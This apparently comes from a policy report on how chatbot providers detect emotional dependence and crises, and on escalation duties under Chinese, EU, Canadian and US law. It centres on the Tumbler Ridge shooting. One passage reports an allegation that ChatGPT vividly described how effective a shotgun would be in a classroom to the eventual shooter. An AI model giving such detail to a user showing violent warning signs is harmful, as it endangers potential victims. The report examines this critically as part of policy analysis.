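The cheapest method is to measure use. The provider's servers already record when sessions start and end, so a program can add up hours, count messages and note whether someone is talking at four in the morning, all without processing the conversation itself. But the program treats the housebound woman, Zhang and a truly dependent user much the same.

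The next method is to run the messages through a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories. Today it is often a language model with written instructions, which might describe a user who prefers the chatbot to people, or who neglects work or sleep to keep talking. The classifier scores each conversation, and the company flags those that score above a threshold it has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more dependent users but also flags more healthy ones. Role-play makes classification harder, because on a companion app "I can't live without you" may be a line the user wrote for a character.

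A single conversation seldom shows whether a user is emotionally dependent, so a better system stores scores or short summaries under the user's account and looks for changes, such as a user who mentioned friends in March but has stopped by June. OpenAI has built something similar, called "safety summaries", for the more acute dangers of self-harm and harm to others, but it does not yet cover dependence. The company calls recognising risk that builds up over time "a difficult, long-term challenge", because the signals can be subtle and spread across many messages. Storing this information also reduces privacy the most, since the company ends up holding a running record of someone's psychological state. That record is still incomplete if the person divides their time between two apps.

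Finally, clinicians can read a sample of conversations to check whether the classifier's labels make sense, or employees can review every flagged account before the company acts. The second approach means that strangers routinely read intimate conversations, many of them from users who are not emotionally dependent.

None of these steps requires a legal name or a government database, though memory does need a stable account.

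### What companies and researchers have measured

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. DIGIT, a technology news site, also reported OpenAI's lower figure for messages, 0.03 percent. Platformer calculated that the user figure amounted to 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the same share would now be at least 1.35 million people, though it is unclear whether the share has stayed the same.

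OpenAI tried to distinguish healthy engagement from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Such attachment is close to this report's definition of dependence. The figure covers only potential cases, because the company inferred it from conversations and did not examine anybody. OpenAI also warned that small differences in method can change the result a lot when something is this rare.

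MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* summarises two studies that researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published earlier in 2025. For one, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million interactions, with no person reading the conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The vast majority of conversations showed no signs of empathy, affection or support. Even among heavy users of the voice mode, emotionally expressive talk made up a large part of use for only a small group.

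The other study was a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text or to one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness and dependence with questionnaires. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and dependence, and socialised less. However, the researchers did not assign how long each person used it. Lonely people may have talked to it more, so the trial doesn't show that long use caused the harm.

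In the trial, personal conversations contained more emotional expression and were associated with more loneliness, but with less dependence at moderate levels of use. Conversations about impersonal topics were associated with more dependence, especially among heavy users. If this holds outside the trial, a classifier that looks for emotional language would often flag the wrong people.

A newer Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), measured attachment and dependence separately. It ran classifiers over about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and found severe attachment in roughly 1 in 1,200 and severe reliance or dependency in about 1 in 2,500. These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's share of users, but they support the view that many attached people are not dependent.

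Good evidence on the accuracy of detection is much scarcer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives a score for emotional reliance that rose from 0.507 to 0.976 between the August and October 2025 versions of the model. The score measures how often the model's replies in difficult test conversations followed the company's policy. It is not a detection rate, because a model can reply well to dependent users without anybody having identified them. Long conversations, where one would expect to find the most dependent users, are a further problem. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists them among the places where the company's safeguards need strengthening.

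Disagreement among human experts also limits how accurately dependence can be detected. Clinicians who graded the model's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Judging from a transcript whether a stranger is dependent is surely no easier than judging whether a reply was appropriate. To know how accurate a detector is, a regulator would need the share of dependent users it misses and the share of healthy users it flags, but OpenAI's published scores include neither figure.

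### Why most alarms could be false

Both numbers matter because dependence is rare. If OpenAI's 0.15 percent is the true share of dependent people, 1,500 of every 1,000,000 users are dependent. No measured error rates exist for this purpose, so this example assumes that the detector catches 90 percent of dependent users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would find 1,350 of the 1,500 dependent users and wrongly flag 9,985 of the other 998,500.

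The share of flags that are right is

true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%.

So a detector that sounds excellent would be wrong about seven of every eight people it flagged. That proportion depends heavily on the false alarm rate and on how common dependence is among a particular service's users.

| Share of users dependent | Healthy users wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
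|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | about 12% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | about 57% |
| 5% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | about 83% |

The last row represents a companion app whose users are far more likely to be dependent than those of a general assistant. The 5 percent figure is invented, but the rate is certainly higher than for a general assistant. Monitoring makes more sense on a service built for romance than on one that people mostly use for email and homework, which is an argument for the narrower scope that China's regulators chose in the final text.

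Repeated checks would falsely flag more people. If the detector ran every week with a 1 percent error rate and its mistakes were independent, 41 percent of healthy users would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. The true share would be lower because real mistakes are not independent, and the detector would keep flagging the same people, probably including the housebound woman.

The arithmetic also casts some doubt on the 0.15 percent figure itself. If it is a raw count of users a classifier flagged, it includes false alarms. A detector that catches 90 percent of dependent users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other users would produce that figure if only about 0.06 percent of users were dependent. With a false alarm rate of 0.15 percent, it would produce the same figure even if no users were dependent. OpenAI may have corrected for false alarms, and a cautious classifier could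 also have missed many dependent users, so the true share may equally be higher.

Human review could remove many of the false alarms, but if each of the 11,335 flags took ten minutes, a company would need about 47 full-time reviewers for every million users checked weekly. A service with 900 million users would need more than 40,000 reviewers, and most of the private conversations they read would be from people flagged by mistake.

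How much these errors matter depends on how the company responds to a flag. Under Article 18, a false alarm produces a pop-up reminder that the user can close. But a provider may have to call a user's mother when the user is in danger, and flags that are wrong seven times out of eight are too unreliable for that. China's rules reflect this to some extent, since signs of overdependence alone lead only to the reminder.

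The mild response also limits what the monitoring can achieve. Liu Xiaochun, an academic quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), says systems should tell users who confuse virtual bonds with real relationships, "This is a machine, not a real person." Many attached users already know that. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post in which a Replika user called the companion "an AI, a program" and worried about what would become of it after the user was gone. If a system correctly flagged a user like this, the reminder would tell them something they already knew.

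### What European law permits

European law makes it difficult for a company to monitor all its users for dependence by default, though it does not forbid looking for dependence. The main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, including mental health, unless a listed exception applies. Claiming to hold only chat messages would be a weak defence, because the EU's Court of Justice has read the category broadly. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer will take them. A score for pathological dependence reveals much more about a person's health than such an order does.

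The exception most useful to a company is explicit consent. Consent has to be free, specific and informed, so a sentence deep in the terms of service isn't enough. An app could ask, "Would you like us to tell you if you seem to be relying on this too much?" and monitor those who agree, though the people in most trouble might refuse. Another exception covers vital interests, but only when the person is incapable of consenting, which is rarely true of someone who can type. Legislators could also require monitoring for reasons of substantial public interest, if the law were proportionate and contained safeguards. A detector with the error rates in the first row of the table would be hard to justify as proportionate.

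The EU's often-cited ban on general monitoring is a further barrier, but a limited one. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, rules out any general obligation on "intermediary services", which carry or host other people's information, to monitor what they transmit or store. A companion chatbot writes half of the conversation itself, and whether its provider counts as an intermediary is unsettled. A site that hosts characters created by its users has a stronger case for being one, at least for the characters. The ban also restrains governments, not companies, so a provider that chooses to monitor need only comply with the GDPR.

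A government that avoided Article 8 on this technicality would still have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In the 2012 Netlog case, the Court of Justice rejected an order that would have required a social network to filter everything its users stored, looking for pirated music. It did so partly because the filter would interfere with users' right to protection of their personal data. A user could make much the same argument against a law requiring every chatbot company to analyse every customer's emotions.

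The AI Act bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats them elsewhere as high-risk. These rules cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices therefore exclude the analysis of written text, but they include inferences from the way a person types.

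The rules apply to a companion chatbot that infers from a trembling voice that its user is lonely, but not to one that infers it from a written sentence such as "nobody has called me since Sunday". This boundary is strange, because the written sentence is probably better evidence of loneliness and is no less intimate. In Europe, the effective limit for text is therefore data protection law.

Chinese law also treats health data as sensitive and usually requires separate consent to use it. The difference is that China's Personal Information Protection Law also lets companies process data without consent when a legal duty requires it. A Chinese provider can argue that the Interim Measures create such a duty. European legislators could create one too, but they would have to defend it in a court that has struck down monitoring before.

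### Aggregate analysis and detection on the device

Two technical approaches are meant to give the benefits of monitoring with less intrusion. One is to study users only in aggregate. Anthropic does this for conversations with Claude using a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. The system then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a description of each group, with instructions to leave out private details. The system drops groups below a minimum size and checks for any identifying information that remains. Analysts see the descriptions and totals but not the conversations.

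Totals may be all that a regulator who supervises companies needs. They can show that dependence doubled after an update, or that it clusters around one type of character, and the regulator can then make the company change the product. Classification errors also do less damage in totals, because an analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for false alarms. Those rates can't show whether a particular person was flagged wrongly.

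Aggregate analysis can't direct help to a particular user, so it can't trigger the pop-up that Article 18 requires. It also detects changes over time poorly if it samples conversations instead of following accounts. Users' privacy also depends on the company's restraint, because its servers still process the full text. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam, and then removed them. Few people would object to that, but it shows that a company can trace a pattern in aggregate data back to the accounts behind it.

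The other approach is to run the detector on the user's own phone. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, recommended something similar in an interview with Legal Daily (2026), saying that companion robots should process data locally wherever possible and not store it in the cloud. A separate guideline that TC260 is considering, which SESEC also describes, would have AI services offer a privacy mode without cloud transmission or long-term storage.

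A detector on the user's phone could store months of scores locally and warn the user when the scores changed, without the company ever learning of it. It would make as many mistakes as the same detector on a server, but they would do less harm, because only the user would see a false alarm and the user would know it was false. This looks like the best available arrangement for a pop-up warning.

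Local detection has some serious limits. Most chatbots run on the company's servers, so the company still receives the conversation, and local detection only prevents it from also compiling a psychological profile. A detector on the phone misses whatever the user says on a laptop, and the user can switch the detector off or delete its records. Neither the company nor a regulator can easily learn how often the detector is wrong unless some users volunteer their results, though an inspector can still test the app on their own phone.

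Detection on the device also stops being private once a rule requires the software to tell someone else about the danger. After one update, the software that shows a lonely man a warning could send the same finding to his wife, his doctor or an official.

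## Alerting families, emergency contacts and the police

An escalation duty requires a company to tell someone outside the conversation, such as a guardian, an emergency contact or the police, about a user at risk. The user cannot take back such an alert once it has been made, whereas they can close a pop-up. Lawmakers mostly reserve the duty for suicide and violence, where someone can die if the company tells no one.

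### From a hotline number to a police report

Companies can respond to a user in danger in several ways, and some require them to know much more about the user than others.

| Response | What it takes | Observation level |
|---|---|---|
| Show a hotline in the chat | Software that recognises a crisis in what the user writes | 1 |
| Pass the conversation to a human reviewer | An employee who reads it | 1, or 2 if the reviewer can see whose account it is |
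| Call a guardian or emergency contact | A name and a working phone number | 2 |
| Report the user to the police | Enough information for officers to find the person | 3 |

Showing a user a hotline isn't strictly escalation, because nobody outside the conversation learns anything. It also requires little extra observation, since the chatbot already has to process the message to answer it. The twelve American state laws on companion chatbots all require showing a hotline, and few require more.

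Human review reduces false alarms, but it means a stranger reads the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that if a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, a small team read the conversation and could refer it to the police when it saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police at the time, citing users' privacy. A month later it introduced parental controls, under which it alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress. This is roughly what China requires for everyone, though OpenAI does it voluntarily and only for families that sign up.

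Sending alerts for all users would be a very large operation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a company called a relative in only the clearest tenth of those cases, it would still make over 100,000 calls a week. Many of those calls would be mistaken, for the same reasons that most alarms about rare conditions are false.

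### Emergency contacts in China

Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to collect details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration, and Article 13 requires them to contact that person when a user clearly intends suicide or self-harm, or faces major financial loss.

The company has to collect an emergency contact's phone number in advance, because someone who is about to hurt themselves may refuse to give it. It therefore builds a list of the relatives and friends of its users, most of whom will never have such an emergency. If users could choose whether to name a contact, the list would be shorter, but some of the people who most need a contact would not name one.

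Article 13 doesn't require the company to call the police, though the person the company contacts may call them. The rule works badly when the guardian is the cause of the distress. Calling the home of a 16-year-old who wants to die because of what happens there doesn't help the teenager, and may put them in more danger.

Jeremy Daum argues persuasively that the draft's human takeover might make things worse, because a stranger would suddenly arrive. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person, and the takeover would have revealed, in the middle of a crisis, that people had access to their conversations all along. Talking to a stranger can help, as crisis lines show, but their callers have chosen to do so.

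The regulators dropped the takeover but kept the call to the contact, which removed the stranger Daum described. It isn't clear that this better protects the user's privacy, because many people would rather have a stranger know they are suicidal than have their mother know.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Pressure for police reporting comes largely from one case in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, which Giansante describes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated moderation flagged the ChatGPT account of a local teenager who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police. The company decided that the messages didn't show the signs of "credible and imminent planning" its policy required, so it banned the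 account and told no one. The teenager kept using ChatGPT through other accounts.

On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she shot and killed eight people, six of them under 14, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, only after her identity became public.

The ban looks like a poor response in retrospect. It stopped the company from monitoring the account that had worried its staff, it alerted nobody else, and she got round it. To keep her out, the company would have had to recognise her on any account she used, which in practice means verifying users' identities.

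Politicians reacted within weeks. Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and complained afterwards that they had brought no "substantial new safety protocols". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said OpenAI had to make changes or the government would regulate AI companies. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI could potentially have prevented the killings and called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police.

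OpenAI lowered its threshold for alerting the police. It wrote in an open letter to the Canadian government that, under its recent changes, it would now report conversations like the shooter's, and it promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to apologise to the town and met Solomon, reportedly to discuss having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to refer them to the police. At the end of May, Giansante noted that OpenAI had not yet explained how it would carry out its commitments.

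The argument shifted in September, when the magazine Mother Jones published details of the alleged conversations. In one, the chatbot vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Solomon had not known of the specific exchanges, and that his office said they raised serious questions about OpenAI's response to warning signs. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general had asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to a Canadian Press report from October 2026.

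It's uncertain whether a report in June 2025 would have saved anyone. RCMP officers had already visited the family's home over the teenager's mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A tip about gun violence might have made them look at the case again, or it might have led only to another visit eight months before the attack.

### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government responded on 10 June 2026 by introducing *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), also called the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. It covers chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship over several sessions, if they have enough users or the cabinet designates them as a significant risk. This definition, like California's, probably includes general assistants.

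Section 51 contains the main crisis duty. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human. This resembles the Chinese draft's takeover but largely meets Daum's objection, because the user decides whether to contact the human. The rule stays at level 1. A suicidal user may still experience the interruption as a rejection, and a novelist writing a murder scene may trigger it by mistake.

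Section 17 of the bill requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a chatbot operator "should notify" the RCMP and what it should tell them, but the bill does not order operators to report users to the police. An operator's legal duty to act responsibly consists of obeying sections 49 to 57 and certain data-access orders, so ignoring the guidelines would not in itself breach that duty.

The guidelines could still have a large effect, because section 17 starts from a low threshold. It refers to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. It doesn't mention imminence, whereas OpenAI's old policy looked for planning that was credible and imminent. The Commission could choose narrower circumstances, but if it didn't, a company that followed the guidelines closely would report many more people than OpenAI did in 2025.

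Regulations could also create a binding duty later, without a new Act of Parliament. Section 52 requires operators to carry out any measures that regulations set for users who express an intention to harm themselves or others. Its wording seems broad enough to include police reports, though it doesn't mention them.

Two provisions that sound like privacy protections protect chatbot users less than they appear to. Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires operators to search proactively for "harmful content", which the Act defines with a list that includes child sexual abuse material, hatred and incitement to violence. The list doesn't include a user's statement that she wants to die, and a company needs software that checks every message for a crisis in order to interrupt one under section 51. Section 11 exempts private messaging on social media and other online services, but not conversations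 with chatbots, which many users would consider at least as private.

Section 58 requires each operator to give the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan must include any criteria the operator has for notifying the police, how many notifications it made, which agencies it notified and in what circumstances. The operator must publish the plan without personal information or the circumstances of individual reports. It can also withhold confidential commercial or technical information, and some companies may try to argue that this includes their criteria.

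The bill was still before the House of Commons' heritage committee on 1 December 2026. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, testified that day that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 of them to the cabinet and 31 to a Commission that doesn't exist yet (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The Commission would have to settle the police guidelines, among other matters. In June, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of an AI safety group, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness depended on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026). A separate bill, C-22, covers police powers to demand data, and its secret ministerial orders worry the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026).

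### Search and privacy under the Canadian Charter

The justice minister must publish a statement on how each government bill affects the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, Canada's constitutional bill of rights. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled on 19 October, lists section 8 of the Charter, the right to be secure against unreasonable search or seizure, among the rights the bill engages. It explains that a law authorising the state to intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy must appropriately balance privacy against the state's interest and allow no more intrusion than reasonably necessary.

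The statement came more than four months after the bill. Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, writes that most of the statement repeats the one for C-63, an earlier online harms bill, and that the new analysis concerns the ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the accompanying age checks. He finds that analysis weak and says it cites no evidence, case law or foreign comparisons.

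Section 8 protects people from the state, so whether it applies to a company that searches conversations depends largely on whether the company acts on its own initiative. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a Winnipeg bus station opened a locker, found marijuana and called the police. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards were not agents of the state, because they would have opened the locker without any police involvement. But it also held that the officers who then searched the locker and took the drugs needed a warrant.

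By that reasoning OpenAI's scanning is private, because the company was flagging conversations before any minister took an interest. Its decisions to refer users are less clearly its own. It changed its criteria around the time ministers were threatening to legislate, so a defence lawyer could argue that it now reports some people because the state told it to. That argument would be stronger once a public commission had written the criteria, but it might still fail because OpenAI had a policy of referring serious threats well before the shooting.

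### For and against a duty to warn

The usual model for a duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court decided in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the victim. The court reasoned that therapy is no longer confidential once the public is in danger.

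Giansante argues that AI companies should have a legal duty comparable to those of banks, which must report transactions that suggest money laundering, and health professionals, who must report patients who pose a serious threat. Those duties exist because society does not trust either group to set its own threshold when the consequences could be catastrophic. An AI company currently faces no penalty for wrongly staying silent, and it has a commercial reason not to become known for reporting its customers. Tumbler Ridge fits this argument well because OpenAI didn't need to watch anyone more closely. Its employees had already read the messages, and some of them wanted to call the police.

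The comparison with therapy is limited because a therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask another question. A reviewer at a chatbot company reads a transcript from a stranger, who may be angry, joking or working on a screenplay. The reviewer may have months of the person's exact words, which a therapist lacks, but not the training or the relationship that would help interpret them.

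An independent body could supply some of the missing expertise. The protocol that Altman and Solomon reportedly discussed, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations, would be a step toward this. Trained assessors who received cases from several companies might notice when a person banned from one service had turned up on another. They could read a conversation without the user's name and ask for it only if they decided the threat was credible. Companies would no longer have to make a decision for which they lack both the expertise and the democratic authority. But another institution would be reading intimate conversations, and if it were a government body, the state would have those conversations even in the cases it dismissed.

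Michael Geist makes the best-developed argument against mandatory reporting in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a column he wrote soon after the shooting. He distinguishes rules on what a chatbot says from rules that make companies monitor what users say. He argues that a low reporting threshold could expose innocent users to police investigations or worse. Mandatory reporting would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies hold people's emails, text messages and stored documents, and the same logic would apply to nearly everything anyone writes.

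Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the shooter would have been better than banning her. He would make companies publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. If those standards prove too strict, the government can develop uniform ones. That concession brings him closer to his opponents than the column's title suggests. Section 58 of Bill C-34 contains much of what he asked for.

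Experience with other reporting duties supports his worry about low thresholds. American financial institutions, including banks, casinos and money transfer firms, filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank risks a penalty if it misses a criminal but risks almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer, so it reports freely. A reporting duty with heavy fines would give chatbot companies the same incentives. In an Epoch Times opinion article, a Canadian civil liberties group raises a similar concern about the bill's unclear obligations and its penalties of up to 3 percent of a company's global revenue.

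A duty to warn may also discourage people from talking. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff*, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5 percent. Dangerous patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided treating them. This is a single statistical study of a rare event, and its finding may not apply to chatbots, but it is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives.

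In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes want an independent regulator with real powers over chatbots, but they too caution against putting reporting first. They say it raises privacy and Charter concerns and neglects companies' earlier design decisions. The Mother Jones allegations considerably strengthen the point about design. If the chatbot did describe the effect of a shotgun in a classroom, OpenAI had a defective product as well as a poor reporting policy, and inspectors could have looked for the defect without reading anyone's conversations.

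The most defensible duty would require a company to report only threats that its own staff have read and judged to be credible and serious. It would require no new monitoring and would cover situations like the one at OpenAI, as long as the threat didn't have to be imminent. But a company could escape the duty by having nobody read flagged conversations. Published figures of the kind Geist wants would help to reveal this, since a company with hundreds of millions of users and no referrals would look suspicious.

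### Why compelled searches are a problem in the United States

The Fourth Amendment would be an obstacle for an American legislature that went beyond this narrow duty and made companies search for threats. It forbids unreasonable government searches and generally requires a warrant, which a judge issues only with probable cause.

The Fourth Amendment does not bind private parties acting on their own, as the Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). A chatbot company may therefore search its own records for threats and give the police what it finds. A federal statute bars certain communications providers from disclosing messages, but it makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the police may examine whatever the company already examined, but they usually need a warrant to look further.

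A private search can still fall under the Fourth Amendment if the government requires or encourages it. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol in some cases and permitted them to in others. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the permitted tests, because the government had removed the legal barriers to them, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a share of the results.

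A law that required a company to search every conversation and report threats to the police would be a much clearer case. The company would very probably count as the government's agent. No judge could issue a warrant to search the conversations of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, so the search would be unlawful unless an exception applied. Courts could then exclude the messages from a criminal trial, along with any other evidence the police found because of them. A badly designed reporting law could therefore make it harder to convict the people reported under it.

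Congress avoided this difficulty in its law on images of child sexual abuse, section 2258A of the federal criminal code. Online providers that learn of such images must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports on to the police. But the law expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for the images. Most large companies search anyway, to keep the material off their services. Appeals courts have generally held that these searches don't make the companies government agents, as the Eighth Circuit did for AOL in *United States v. Stevenson* (2013).

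*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows that the organisation receiving the reports can itself conduct a government search. AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to a customer's email to a known image of abuse. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an analyst there opened the message and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least acted as the government's agent, and that it had conducted its own search by examining more than AOL had. Ackerman's conviction still stood because the courts later found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

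If a statute set up an American version of the independent assessment panel and required companies to send it threats, courts would probably treat it as part of the government, as happened with NCMEC. Its experts could then read what a company's reviewers had already read, but would need a warrant or an emergency to search the rest of the account. That would make the panel less useful, because the rest of the account often shows whether a message is a threat or part of a short story.

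Some compelled searches are constitutional. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld the warrantless drug tests because they served railway safety rather than criminal prosecution. It refused to extend that reasoning in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given the results to the police. The two cases suggest that a law requiring a company to detect suicidal messages and alert a parent is more likely to be constitutional than one requiring it to run the same software and alert the police.

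It is also unclear whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations at all. The amendment protects only reasonable expectations of privacy, and in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no such expectation in their bank's records, which helps explain why Congress can make banks monitor and report. The Sixth Circuit took a different view of email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), reasoning that an email provider merely carries messages, much as the post office does. A chatbot company carries the user's words and also answers them, so either precedent could apply. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that legal privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. Privilege is a different question from search, but prosecutors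 will surely cite the reasoning. Conversations with a chatbot seem much closer to letters than to bank statements, and courts ought to treat them that way.

Even where the amendment applies, excluding evidence matters only if there is a trial. A report that leads officers to a gunman in time has served its purpose even if no jury sees the messages. Users could still ask a court to strike down the law that led to the report.

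Consent avoids most of these problems. An adult who names a friend for the company to call in a crisis has agreed to the monitoring and chosen who will hear about it, and the government has not required any of it. Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can consent for themselves, but it is less clear that they can consent for a 17-year-old who opened the chatbot to talk about those same parents.

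## Real-name registration and age checks

A company that wants to alert a teenager's parents first has to know that the user is a teenager. Companies also need to know which users are minors to follow any rule that treats them differently, such as China's ban on virtual partners for minors. Lawmakers usually call checking a user's age "age verification", a term that covers several different checks, some of which reveal far more about the user than others.

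### Four kinds of check

"Age assurance" is the umbrella term for all methods of establishing a user's age. A user who proves their identity, for example with a passport or national ID number, gives the company a verified legal identity from which it can work out their age. A user who proves their age shows only that they are, say, over 18, and can in principle withhold their name. An age estimate is a guess that software makes from the user's face or how they use their account. A stated age is based on whatever date of birth the user enters.

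| Check | What the provider learns | Observation level |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Who the user is, and therefore how old | 2, or 3 if a state system does the checking and can record it |
| Proof of age | That the user is above or below a certain age | 2 |
| Estimated age | A guess about the user | 1 if it comes from account activity, 2 if the user has to send a face or an ID |
| Stated age | A claim that may be false | 1 |

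Level 2 includes both a company that holds a scan of someone's passport and a company that knows only that the person is an adult. If hackers broke into both, only the passport scan would let them identify whose conversations they were reading.

The levels also leave out how long the observation lasts. A company can check a passport once, but to estimate age from behaviour it has to keep analysing the account.

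### How China ties accounts to people

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, forbids companies to provide phone, internet access, posting or messaging services to anyone who does not give their real identity. Phone companies check ID before they sell a SIM card, and since December 2019 they have also had to scan the buyer's face. Most apps therefore send a code to the user's phone instead of asking for an ID card. Other users see only a nickname, but the police can trace the number to a person through the phone company's records.

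Real-name registration by phone number works well for identifying who is responsible for a post, but less well for checking a user's age. A phone number identifies the subscriber, who is often a parent when the phone is a child's.

Since 15 July 2025 people have also been able to use a national online identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. A person registers once with an ID document and a face scan and receives a "network number", a string of letters and digits that does not contain their name. When they sign up for a participating app, the state's system confirms that the number belongs to a real person. The app's owner may not then also ask for ID details unless a law requires them or the user agrees. The service is voluntary. About six million people had activated it by May 2025, when the government published the final rules.

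The government presents the service as a privacy measure, and it does offer some protection, since companies can't leak ID numbers they never receive. But it also shifts information from companies to the police. Under the older method, police who want to know which apps someone uses have to ask the companies. A central service that handles every sign-up could record them all in one place. When the draft came out in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared it to installing a monitor on everyone's online behaviour.

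The Interim Measures add little to this system. In Geopolitechs' translation, Article 12 requires users to register "in accordance with law". Article 14 requires providers to take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting their privacy. Providers must let adults appeal if they are wrongly treated as minors. The text does not specify a method or an acceptable error rate.

Because children under 14 need a guardian's consent, the provider also has to establish who the guardian is, which a phone number can't show.

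### What companion apps check in practice

When ByteDance closed the personas on its general assistant, Doubao, it directed users to its companion app, Maoxiang. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the day the Measures took effect, states only that the platform "may" require age verification. Minor mode turns on automatically if users identify themselves as underage, but otherwise the user or a guardian has to turn it on.

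Once the mode is on, only four characters remain: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. A 15-year-old who wants a virtual boyfriend therefore has an obvious reason not to disclose their age.

Several chatbots that gained users from Doubao and its rival Qianwen went further and began to require ID verification, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Minors can still register with an adult's ID or phone number, as Just Security notes. The company then has the adult's identity on file instead of the child's, and if the child later writes about suicide, the emergency contact may also be wrong.

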